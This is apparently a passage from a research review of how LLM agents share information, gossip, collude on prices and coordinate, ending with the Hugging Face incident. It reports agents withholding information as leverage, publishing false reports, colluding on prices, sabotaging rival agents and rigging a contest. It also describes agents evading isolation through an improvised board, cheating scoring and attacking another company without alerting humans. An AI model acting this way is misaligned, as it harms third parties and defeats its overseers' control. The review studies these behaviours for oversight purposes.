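| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash replied well when requests arrived automatically but was poor at asking and submitting. By contrast, o3 could ask and submit almost perfectly but did not send others what they needed.

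Yadav and colleagues call this deliberate withholding, and o3's written reasoning partly supports them. They classed 39 percent of its notes as explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies "so I can retain what I need". But senders kept a copy of whatever they sent, so that agent had forgotten or misunderstood the rules, and its decision to treat sharing as a trade was partly a mistake.

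The evidence that o3-mini withholds information is weaker. In the normal game, it answered 95 percent of requests truthfully. Its results fell from 50 to 17 percent only when the system began sending requests on every agent's behalf. If o3-mini were simply unwilling to share, automatic requests should not have made its results so much worse. The volume or form of the requests may have contributed to the drop.

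The effects of the remedies also don't clearly distinguish refusal from incompetence. The bonus helped o3 most, as expected if o3 lacked a reason to share. But GPT-5-mini, whose main failure was also not replying, improved more with the protocol than with the bonus. The protocol tells agents to answer requests, so it can correct a misunderstanding about what cooperation requires. An operator could try such an instruction first, since it costs nothing, and pay for sharing only if the instruction fails.

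Yadav and colleagues also tested hiding other agents' revenue. GPT-5-mini then completed 49 percent more tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini completed more than twice as many, though still very few. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15 percent fewer. Seeing peers' earnings may have made some models competitive. However, the researchers removed public system messages and the agents' notes from earlier rounds at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the change came from hiding revenue.

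### Facts that never reach the group

An agent that is willing to share may still fail to see that its information matters. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks. Suppose four agents have to choose between two suppliers. All four know the same two facts in favour of the first supplier, and each knows a different fact in favour of the second. Each agent alone has more reasons to choose the first supplier, even though the group has four reasons to choose the second and only two to choose the first.

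Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four Claude agents, 400 times for each model, and the agents voted after a discussion. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 percent of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance. Single agents that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the tasks themselves were not too hard.

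The low scores show how strongly the shared facts misled most groups, but not whether agents kept quiet about what only they knew or mentioned it and failed to persuade the others. These problems need different remedies. Asking each agent to list its private facts before the discussion would help if agents were keeping quiet, but not if the group ignores a lone dissenter.

Anthropic tested how well AI agents make decisions when one of their sources lies. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on overlapping reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent was not warned. In the route task, Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time regardless of how often the scout lied, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent as the lying rate increased.

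A more suspicious agent would do better with the lying scout but might dismiss the one group member who holds the decisive fact, so Anthropic argues that making agents more suspicious in general would only replace one failure with the other. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, which suggests that an agent can learn to judge reports by how well they fit with other evidence. This is hardest with gossip, because only the recipient in the donation game sees what the donor did, whereas the scouts' reports overlapped and eventually exposed the liar.

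### False reports and unfair exclusion

Some of Zhu and colleagues' agents published false reports without being told to. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent praised a donor for cooperating after the donor had refused. A Qwen3 agent received 5 from a donor, then announced that the donor had refused and advised everyone to stop helping that donor. Recipients in this game gain nothing from either lying or telling the truth.

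The researchers also added two deliberate liars, which always refused to help, praised each other and accused the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the liars. If an agent donates and then reads that it refused, it knows its accuser is lying and can discount what that accuser writes about others. A new agent can't do this yet because it has no past actions to compare with the accusations.

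Average earnings can also hide the harm to agents that are wrongly accused. Suppose each deal an honest buyer's agent makes has a 10 percent chance of producing a false report of cheating, and sellers refuse any buyer with a single bad report. After four deals, an honest buyer has a 34 percent chance of being shut out (1 − 0.9⁴). If sellers wait for two bad reports, the chance falls to about 5 percent, and a persistent cheat cheats only one more seller. But after ten deals, the chance under the two-report rule rises to 26 percent, so old reports also need to expire.

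This assumes that errors are independent. Copies of one model may all misread the same kind of case, and colluding agents can supply a second false report as easily as the first. The biases that Pires and colleagues found could also cause repeated errors about the same agents, for instance because of the names their owners gave them.

How much exclusion an operator should accept depends on how much welfare the misconduct destroys. In the donation game, every refusal reduces the group's total payoff by 4, and without reputation most models refused every time. Gossip can be worthwhile there even if it causes many mistakes. In the small market, a buyer that reopens a deal and gets the price down from 80 to 75 takes 5 from the seller but leaves total welfare at 40. Shutting out an honest buyer loses all 40. Unless reopened deals make sellers stop trading, a strict reputation system could do more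 harm than the behaviour it punishes.

The market's operator can also check some of what the two sides report. It knows the agreed price and the final price, so nobody has to rely on gossip to learn that a deal was reopened. Messages from the two sides are still useful for explaining why, for example because the seller shipped the wrong item. If the operator publishes the verified prices and lets both sides comment, a false accuser can dispute only the reason the deal was reopened.

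## Shared prices and collusion among sellers

A public record of prices can help an operator catch a dishonest buyer, but it also lets sellers collude tacitly, each avoiding a price cut because the others would see and match it.

### How quickly rivals notice a price cut

Suppose three sellers offer the same item, which costs them 60 each, and 30 buyers a week will pay up to 100 for it. If all three charge 100, they split the buyers evenly and each earns a profit of 400 a week. A seller that charges 99 wins all 30 buyers and earns 1,170. Suppose that once the others notice, they cut their prices to 60 permanently, so that nobody makes a profit. The seller then has to weigh 400 a week indefinitely against 1,170 a week until the others notice.

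More generally, suppose n equal sellers together earn Π per period at the high price, and rivals notice a cut after k periods. Each seller gives profit in the next period δ times as much weight as profit now, where δ is its discount factor. Holding the high price is worth

(Π/n) / (1 − δ).

Undercutting earns about Π in each of k periods and nothing afterwards, which is worth

Π(1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ).

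Holding the price is at least as good when 1/n ≥ 1 − δ^k, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)^(1/k).

The table shows the lowest discount factor that can sustain the high price.

| Sellers | Noticed after 1 period | After 3 periods | After 10 periods |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Faster price data make collusion easier, because even fairly impatient sellers can sustain it. Having more sellers makes it harder, because each has a smaller share of the collusive profits to lose and can win more customers by undercutting the others.

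*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for a rival that notices each price cut only with probability ρ. Applied to two sellers of identical goods, its reasoning implies that collusion holds only if the discount factor is at least 1/(1 + ρ). That threshold is 0.5 if the rival notices every cut and 0.75 if it notices one in three.

Even when prices are hidden, a seller that suddenly loses its customers can guess that a rival has cut its price. If demand normally varies a lot, the seller may take longer to be sure.

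Delay alone may also be a weak safeguard. With three sellers, the condition requires profit earned after the delay to count for at least two thirds as much as profit today. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, profit four years away still counts for that much, so a delay of three months would hardly discourage sellers that expect to stay in the market. The delay matters more if sellers may soon leave, if one order is worth years of ordinary sales, or if costs change so often that nobody can tell an old price cut from a normal adjustment.

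The condition shows when a high price can last, but researchers have to watch particular agents set prices to find out whether sellers will ever reach that price.

### What LLM agents do with rivals' prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices but only its own sales and profit. The agents could not exchange messages. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest that they cooperate.

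The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two versions of the instructions. With both versions, prices rose above the competitive level, the price at which neither seller could gain in a single period by changing its own price alone. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit, the two sellers together earned close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. When the instructions instead mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

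The agents' behaviour partly fits the theory. They tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices, and this response faded over several periods. Some wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main results also held in a later check with GPT-5.2.

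Because these agents always saw the rival's price, the experiment could not show how much that information contributed. Keppo and colleagues varied which agents had it in a similar market with two agents running on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. When both agents saw each other's past prices, their prices settled at an average of 1.80, 22 percent above the competitive price. When only one agent saw the other's past prices, the average was 1.58, 7 percent above the competitive price.

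In a typical run with unequal information, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The other agent tried a higher price, got no response and then undercut its rival at 1.55. This shows that a seller may give up on a high price if its rival cannot see the increase. But the main experiments did not include a case where both agents were uninformed, so they can't separate the effect of less information from that of unequal information.

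Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, varied the price information given to seller agents running on Gemini 3 Flash. They measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit. Agents that saw a full history of both sellers' prices reached about 1. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the score, as did replacing the period-by-period history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further.

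With full histories and visible prices, the agents also discussed the rival in 96 to 99 percent of their notes, in terms such as avoiding a price war, compared with only 3 to 6 percent with summaries and hidden prices. Each version had five runs, and results varied widely between them, so the halving is a rough estimate. Still, this is the most direct evidence that seeing a rival's prices helps LLM agents keep their own high.

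#### When some sellers cannot see

Hiding prices had a weaker effect when the sellers used different kinds of agents. In another market, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that had a full price history with one that worked from a summary. On the small market's scale, where the cost is 60 and buyers pay up to 100, the market price averaged about 99 when each agent could see the other's prices. It fell to about 85, still far above cost, when the second agent could not see the first's prices. That agent learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and it earned 71 percent of the two sellers' combined profit near the end of the run. These figures come from one run of each version.

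Some simpler pricing programs may also reach near-collusive prices without seeing rivals' prices. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) studies sellers that learn only from their own prices and sales. In its simulations, final prices ranged from near-competitive to near-collusive, depending partly on how much demand fluctuated and how the sellers experimented.

#### The same information, different models

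Sellers that can see each other's prices don't always collude. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers for 200 periods. Each seller saw all four prices from the last 20 periods, but only its own sales and profit. When all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79 percent of the extra profit available from colluding. Sellers using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72 percent, and those using a DeepSeek model captured 24 percent. Sellers using GPT-5 nano captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly price.

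Lee also had different models compete with each other. Gemini opened with the highest price and tended to keep it high, while Claude and DeepSeek priced slightly below it and earned more. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a reliable threat of retaliation keeps prices high. The other models may instead have followed Gemini's visible price. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, and a more capable price leader might not let others take its customers for so long.

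Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five, but they compare all of these with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as more sellers enter, and Lee gives 1.33 for four sellers in a market with the same demand and costs. Against that price, Keppo and colleagues' four sellers were about 23 percent above the competitive level, similar to their result for two. The same calculation gives about 15 percent for five sellers. Adding sellers did slow the agents down, but it brought prices less close to the competitive level than the reported percentages suggest.

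Agents in these pricing experiments never saw their rivals' profits, so the high prices arose from data that helped them predict rivals' behaviour. Showing agents who earned most could even lower prices if they copied the top earner.

### Matching prices and agreeing on them

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a pricing game with three to eight AI agents acting as sellers, each told to maximise its own profit and each paying the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

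Anthropic calls both results collusion, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Sellers with the same costs and the same product should also end up with matching prices if they compete hard, because each undercuts the others until nobody can go lower. If the wholesale price is 10, identical prices of 10.01 would suggest fierce competition, but identical prices of 18 would not. Anthropic does not report the price levels or the number of runs. It also does not describe a version of the experiment without the listings board, which would show whether the agents needed the board to match prices.

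The level of prices is therefore better evidence of collusion than their similarity. A researcher could also test for collusion by forcing one seller to cut its price for a single round. If the others followed and then everyone returned to the old price, the pattern would resemble the temporary punishments that Fish and colleagues found. Even this would not prove an agreement, because each seller can learn on its own that others respond to price cuts.

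The difference between explicit and tacit collusion matters in law because, as Lee notes, antitrust rules generally require an agreement. The messages in Anthropic's first version would be strong evidence of an agreement, whereas matching prices would not. For the same reason, Bichler and colleagues avoid calling the high prices in their experiments "collusion".

Buyers pay the same high price whether or not sellers collude by exchanging messages, so a ban on messages prevents only some of the harm. Messages probably do help sellers collude, especially when there are many sellers and several possible prices. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) reviews earlier experiments. In one, price announcements raised prices only temporarily. In another, standard announcements supported collusion between two sellers but not among more, while free-form messages also worked in larger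 groups.

### What competition authorities treat as harmful

Denmark's experience with ready-mixed concrete shows that an authority can accidentally help sellers coordinate. In 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices that firms actually charged, hoping to strengthen competition. Prices then rose by 15 to 20 percent. In 1997 the economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard considered whether a business upturn or a shortage of capacity could explain the rise, and found little support for either.

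Transaction prices are especially useful to a cartel because they include discounts. A firm that keeps its list price at 100 but privately charges 90 can win customers before its rivals notice. Once an authority publishes the 90, the firm loses most of that advantage. The Danish case covers one industry and has no similar market without published prices for comparison, so it does not show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

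Authorities look at several features of shared data, and the first is age. Last year's price may be a poor guide to what a firm charges now, but sellers who share their plans for future prices can settle on one before anyone risks losing customers.

It also matters whether the data identify individual firms. If three sellers each ask 100 and one secretly drops to 91, the published average falls to 97. The other two can tell that someone cut its price, but not who. They don't need to know who if they respond by cutting prices across the whole market. With eleven sellers, the same cut lowers the average by less than 1, which ordinary price changes could easily hide. The OECD warns that aggregated data can still support coordination if firms can infer their rivals' conduct precisely enough.

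LLM agents may find totals harder to use than this arithmetic suggests. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), Gemini agents playing a repeated market game learned to cooperate when they could see the quantity each agent chose. They behaved erratically when they saw only the total, even though it was enough to calculate their own payoffs. The result is hard to interpret, partly because the paper gives no figures for it. The agents that saw only totals also did not know how many opponents they had, which makes cooperation harder to plan. In a second game, where agents bid for shares of a resource, one set of instructions openly encouraged cooperation, and the instructions for the market game may have done the same.

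Guidance issued by US antitrust agencies in 1996 generally protected a health-care price survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure covered at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023 as outdated.

The third feature is who else can see the data. Under European Commission guidelines, information is genuinely public only if customers and competitors can generally obtain it equally easily. Data that sellers exchange privately don't help buyers find a better price, so there is less benefit to weigh against the risk. But publishing data does not guarantee that sharing it is safe, as the Danish case shows, and the OECD's definition of information sharing includes public disclosure. The definition also covers data that pass through platforms or automated tools, and the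 OECD lists AI agents among the new channels.

The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, concerned such a channel. A settlement the department proposed in November 2025 would let RealPage train its models on nonpublic rent data only if the data were at least 12 months old. Keppo and colleagues see their experiment as supporting the theory behind the case. The experiment supports the idea that rivals' data help sellers coordinate, but it removed data from only one seller, whereas a general restriction would affect them all.

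Countries also differ in what an authority has to prove. Several now treat an exchange of information as an offence even without a wider cartel. Some authorities presume that certain exchanges are harmful, while others examine their effects.

### When open prices help buyers

The case for transparency is that it gives sellers a reason to cut prices when buyers could not otherwise compare offers easily. Suppose each of the three sellers charges 100 and serves ten buyers who cannot see the other sellers' prices. A seller that cuts its price to 95 gains no buyers, and its weekly profit falls from 400 to 350, so it has no reason to cut. If all 30 buyers can see every price, the same cut attracts all of them and raises the seller's weekly profit to 1,050.

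Publishing prices therefore makes a price cut more profitable while it lasts, but may shorten the time before rivals match it. The seller gains if buyers respond first, but is left with the 350 if its rivals' agents check prices every minute and match the cut before the next buyer arrives. Automated monitoring can thus weaken competition even when buyers compare prices carefully.

Field studies of mandatory price disclosure have found opposite effects. Israel required supermarket chains to publish their prices online, and the economists Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi found prices fell by 4 to 5 percent. Chile required petrol stations to do the same, and the economist Fernando Luco found their margins rose by roughly a tenth on average. The rise was smaller where drivers searched more, which suggests the effect depends on how many buyers use the information.

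Whether shared prices lead to collusion also depends on how sellers use them. Bichler and colleagues tested pricing programs that use a rival's price to calculate what every alternative price would have earned. When both sellers used such programs, they reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods, while programs that learned only from the results of their own choices typically took about 600,000. One of the programs that used rivals' prices also kept undercutting an LLM agent until the agent gave up its high price. Seeing a rival's prices therefore doesn't automatically make a seller hold back from a profitable cut for fear of a price war, as the LLM agents tended to do.

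Sharing other kinds of market data can have similarly mixed effects. *Asymmetric Information in Dynamic Lending Games* (2026) describes earlier work in which sharing data on capacity use increased competition, and another model in which exchanging capacity data raised firms' profits.

Information about demand can even make collusion harder. In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a third party tells two colluding sellers whether demand is high or low. Undercutting the agreed price is more profitable when demand is high, so sellers that know demand is high are more tempted to do it. Unless they are patient enough, they have to agree on a price below the monopoly price in those periods. Sellers that aren't told about demand can't time their price cuts this way.

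In the small market, the operator could show buyers' agents every current asking price and give sellers' agents only an older average. A seller that cut its price could then win buyers before most rivals learned of the cut. Bichler and colleagues suggest delayed or aggregated feedback for sellers, though their experiments tested hidden prices and summaries, not delays. The operator would also have to stop sellers from sending agents that pose as buyers, since one such agent could pass the current prices to its owner.

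## Field trials, shared workspaces and incidents

Most of the evidence on LLM agents so far comes from games and markets with invented goods, but in December 2025 LLM agents also traded real goods.

### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long trial in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Each person had a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. After that, the employees could not intervene. The agents took turns in random order, posting listings and offers in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners then met to hand over the goods.

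Anthropic also ran three copies of the market with the same people and goods, but nobody carried out those deals. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The trial varied the model but not the information policy.

Because the agents bargained in a shared channel, they could in principle learn from one another's listings, offers and closed deals, but Anthropic does not report how much of the channel's history each agent received. Rival offers sometimes affected prices. For example, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. A Haiku agent selling the same ruby asked $40 and settled for $35. But the two sales also differed in the seller's model and opening price, so they don't show how much the visible competition affected the price.

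The choice of model clearly affected prices. In markets where the median price was $12, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer for the same item. Yet owners rated deals as equally fair whichever model made them, even after seeing their results from all four markets. Each market left them with a different mix of purchases and sales, which may have hidden the price differences. A list of what similar items sold for could help owners notice a weak agent, even if the agents never see the list.

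Parallel markets would also be a good way to test an information policy. Anthropic could have shown agents a list of closed deals in two of the markets and hidden it in the other two. But four markets are too few, because even if the list made no difference, the two markets with the list would have the two best results by chance one time in six. Giving the list to a random half of the agents within each market would provide more data, but informed agents would then trade with uninformed ones. If informed buyers offered less, for example, uninformed sellers would earn less too, so the comparison wouldn't show what happens when everyone has the list or nobody does.

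The trial also gave agents little reason to fight or collude. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and one asked his agent to be nice because he would be dealing with coworkers. Agents whose owners told them to bargain hard did not get clearly better prices. Firms with more at stake might give their agents very different instructions.

### More sellers to choose from

Larger markets are easier to study in simulation. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The researchers valued a purchase that met every requirement at twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase at nothing. If the dish costs $10 on average, a customer who gets everything for $8 gains $12, while one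 who pays $8 at a restaurant without outdoor seating loses $8.

The researchers varied which businesses a customer's agent could see. When shown only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary text search, results got worse as the list grew. In the large restaurant market, going from 3 search results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had set GPT-5 to do as little reasoning as possible, which may have increased its loss.

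Blackwell's theorem would not predict this loss, because an agent that used information competently could ignore the extra results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with longer lists contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted a poor offer because it arrived early. In a separate test, each model chose the first proposal it received between 60 and 100 percent of the time. The first price proposed had a similar influence in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations.

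This weakness could undo the benefit of publishing asking prices. If buyers' agents accept the first tolerable offer, a seller gains more by answering quickly than by cutting its price.

The researchers counted only the customers' gains, though, so the reported losses are not all losses of overall welfare. If a customer overpays for a suitable meal, the restaurant receives the extra money, but a meal that does not meet the customer's needs is a real loss.

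Some businesses also made false claims about their other customers, for example that more than 50,000 were satisfied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost completely resisted such claims, while two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, more often paid the businesses that made them. The agents had no record of past deals to check claims against and could not learn from earlier purchases. The simulation therefore gives little evidence about what a verified price list or reputation system would do.

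### Agents that share a workspace

In August 2026 Anthropic reported several experiments in which agents worked on the same software. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, discussed their work on a forum and reviewed one another's findings. Agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. Separate agents working alone found 21, but they generated about a quarter as much text and had instructions to search only the projects' core code. In the core code, the two groups found roughly the same number of flaws for the same amount of text.

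The forum may have helped agents divide up the work more than it helped them work faster. Agents that shared it built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and only 12 of the flaws they found were also found in the separate searches. But unlike the separate agents, they could also choose where to look, so the forum may not be the only cause of these differences.

Agents that shared a forum could not always combine their work. When up to 80 agents built a game together, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes that never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but largely by keeping to their own files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 had agents that both worked extensively on shared files and got their changes accepted.

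#### Three agents with incompatible instructions

These agents had a common goal. In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model different goals by telling each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

While the agents keep overwriting one another's work, none of their users has a working program. Letting any one agent finish would help its user without making the other two users worse off, so the overwriting counts as conflict under Hammond and colleagues' definition.

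Agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. This assumption could escalate a conflict. Suppose the agent writing in Rust puts its version online and finds it replaced ten minutes later. An intruder or a colleague with different instructions could have replaced it. If the Rust agent assumes sabotage and writes a script that shuts down competing programs, the agent writing in TypeScript sees a deliberate attack. If it retaliates, it seems to confirm the Rust agent's suspicion. In the experiment, agents disabled one another's accounts and disguised hostile code as another agent's work.

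Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **Force:** an agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one gave up.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a way to end the dispute.
- **No settlement:** the dispute continued until time ran out.

With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or without a settlement.

Many truces followed once agents realised that the others were carrying out conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. They left notes in the shared files, apologised, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in. The three goals were still incompatible, because the program could end up in only one language. But agents now had reason to question whoever gave the instructions instead of locking the others out as intruders. The information, which was unrelated to who was ahead, helped each agent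 predict what the others would do and what would make them stop.

The experiment does not prove that this knowledge caused the truces, because Anthropic did not vary it. Agents that asked about one another's goals may already have been more willing to compromise. Researchers could test this directly by telling all three agents about the conflicting instructions at the start of a random half of the runs. In other runs, they could wait an hour before telling the agents, to see whether the explanation still helps once agents have attacked one another. All three agents in a run also used the same model, so they may have escalated or backed down together in ways that a mixed group would not.

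#### Why more capable models were not always gentler

The 98 percent figure describes only how runs with Mythos 5 ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic says these models often succeeded in locking others out before they resolved the dispute.

Understanding other agents and overpowering them are different abilities, and a more capable model may be better at both. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals, so they kept escalating. One Mythos Preview agent considered that the others might be "real colleagues" but still weighed ending the dispute by removing their access. A stronger agent can win before anyone has time to explain, so its users may need to give it the relevant information earlier.

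A truce can also leave users with something they did not ask for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In one run, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It used what it knew about the likely result to its own advantage, much as informed agents in Erdogan and colleagues' trades used exact values to claim more for themselves. The other two agents accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions without asking them.

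### Peer influence in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards and communicated through unauthorised channels, and an internal research model was mainly responsible. The agents left a large record of how they influenced one another.

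Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the record for six days with OpenAI's permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had used an improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there within days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

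Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were looking for a way to cheat the automated scoring. They often recognised that attacking another company was outside their task. One agent acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

There are at least two ways that messages on the board could encourage an agent to join the attack. They could inform it that the attack was working and might yield something useful, or they could make joining seem acceptable because others had. The timing fits the first explanation, since participation among agents using the board was about 20 percent when one of them confirmed an important success, and then rose quickly to over 90 percent. But each new participant also made the attack look more normal, so the timing does not rule out the second.

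The agents' reasoning also points to practical motives. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scoring or gaining access to it. Twenty-five had an assignment from another agent or were following a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons. METR had AI agents classify the reasons and did not check the results in detail. The categories mostly describe what agents hoped to achieve, so they may miss cases where an agent used its peers' behaviour as an excuse.

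#### Giving things up for the group

A few agents ended their own runs early, or risked failing their own tasks, so that the group could learn more about the scoring. Other agents pressured them to do so. METR noticed no attempts to free-ride. In Ilami and Heydari's public-goods game, by contrast, agents gave less as they saw more about one another.

The sacrifices may have been smaller than they sound, because an agent that believes its task is impossible gives up little by ending its run. One agent with plenty of its budget left reasoned that its chance of success might already be close to zero. The agents cooperated at the expense of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which is closer to collusion than to the generosity that public-goods games are meant to measure.

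The agents' training may also have made them unusually willing to follow one another. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written by Anderson for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI considers this an important cause. OpenAI had trained models to work as subordinates of a coordinating agent, and they may have treated requests on the board like instructions from that agent. If so, the incident would be a poor guide to how agents with different training respond to peers.

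Peers sometimes encouraged restraint too. One agent considered emailing a researcher to request access to a dataset and asked the board for permission. Another objected that this would be an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. But neither consulted a human. Across roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting someone, and none in which it did.

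#### Did the board cause the behaviour?

Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Messages from peers may then have given them an excuse for something they were inclined to do anyway. The 1,200 or so agents that used the board were not a random sample of the tens of thousands that took part in the tests.

Suppose 1,000 agents find a board and 700 of them join an attack. The record would look the same whether only 100 or all 700 joined because their peers had. The number is 100 if the other 600 would have joined on learning of the opportunity, even without knowing that any other agent had joined, and 700 if none would have.

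The board's effect on agents' capabilities is easier to establish than its effect on their willingness to act. Agents used it to share discoveries and tools, and METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Most of the agents would have had no such attack to join without the board, but this doesn't show that seeing others take part overcame objections they would otherwise have acted on.

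METR's transcripts cover only agents that used the board. Comparing them with agents that never found it would help only partly, because those agents may have had easier tasks or been less inclined to cheat. METR's investigation also concentrated on July 7 to 13, so it does not explain how agents first came to use such boards. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an alert on June 27 had already led staff to agents using an improvised message board, and staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

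The written reasoning is also hard to interpret. An agent that cites its peers may be giving the real reason for its decision or adding support for a decision it has already made. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, to read the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. This could make the agents seem more altruistic or better coordinated than they were.

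### What each kind of evidence can establish

The field trial shows that agents can complete trades when real owners give them brief and imperfect instructions. Staged markets often avoid this difficulty by giving each agent an exact value. But a trial can measure the effect of shared information only if its organisers vary that information. A firm might reasonably test a list of past prices this way, but not false reports about a competitor, which could harm real users.

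Researchers can run riskier tests in staged workspaces, and can repeat them. Anthropic's 120 runs per model are enough to show large differences in how disputes end, but not how often such disputes happen in practice, because the researchers created a dispute in every run. Anthropic says a behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment, but gives no figure for how common that behaviour is.

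Incident records show agent behaviour that no researcher planned, at a scale few experiments reach. They can prove that something is possible, including things nobody thought to test. But people investigate the cases that go wrong. If agents in other evaluations find a way to communicate but use it harmlessly, or not at all, nobody may report it. Another case came to light in August 2026. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories. Unauthorised coordination is therefore not limited to one company's models, but two cases are not enough to estimate how often it happens.

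Researchers could turn an incident record into a controlled experiment by taking an agent's transcript up to the moment it reads the board and continuing it many times in a sealed simulation. One version would keep all the messages. A second would keep the technical information but remove any sign that other agents had joined. A third would add an objection from a peer. If agents went ahead equally often in the first two versions, their peers' example probably mattered little. Fish and colleagues tested their pricing agents' written plans in a similar way.

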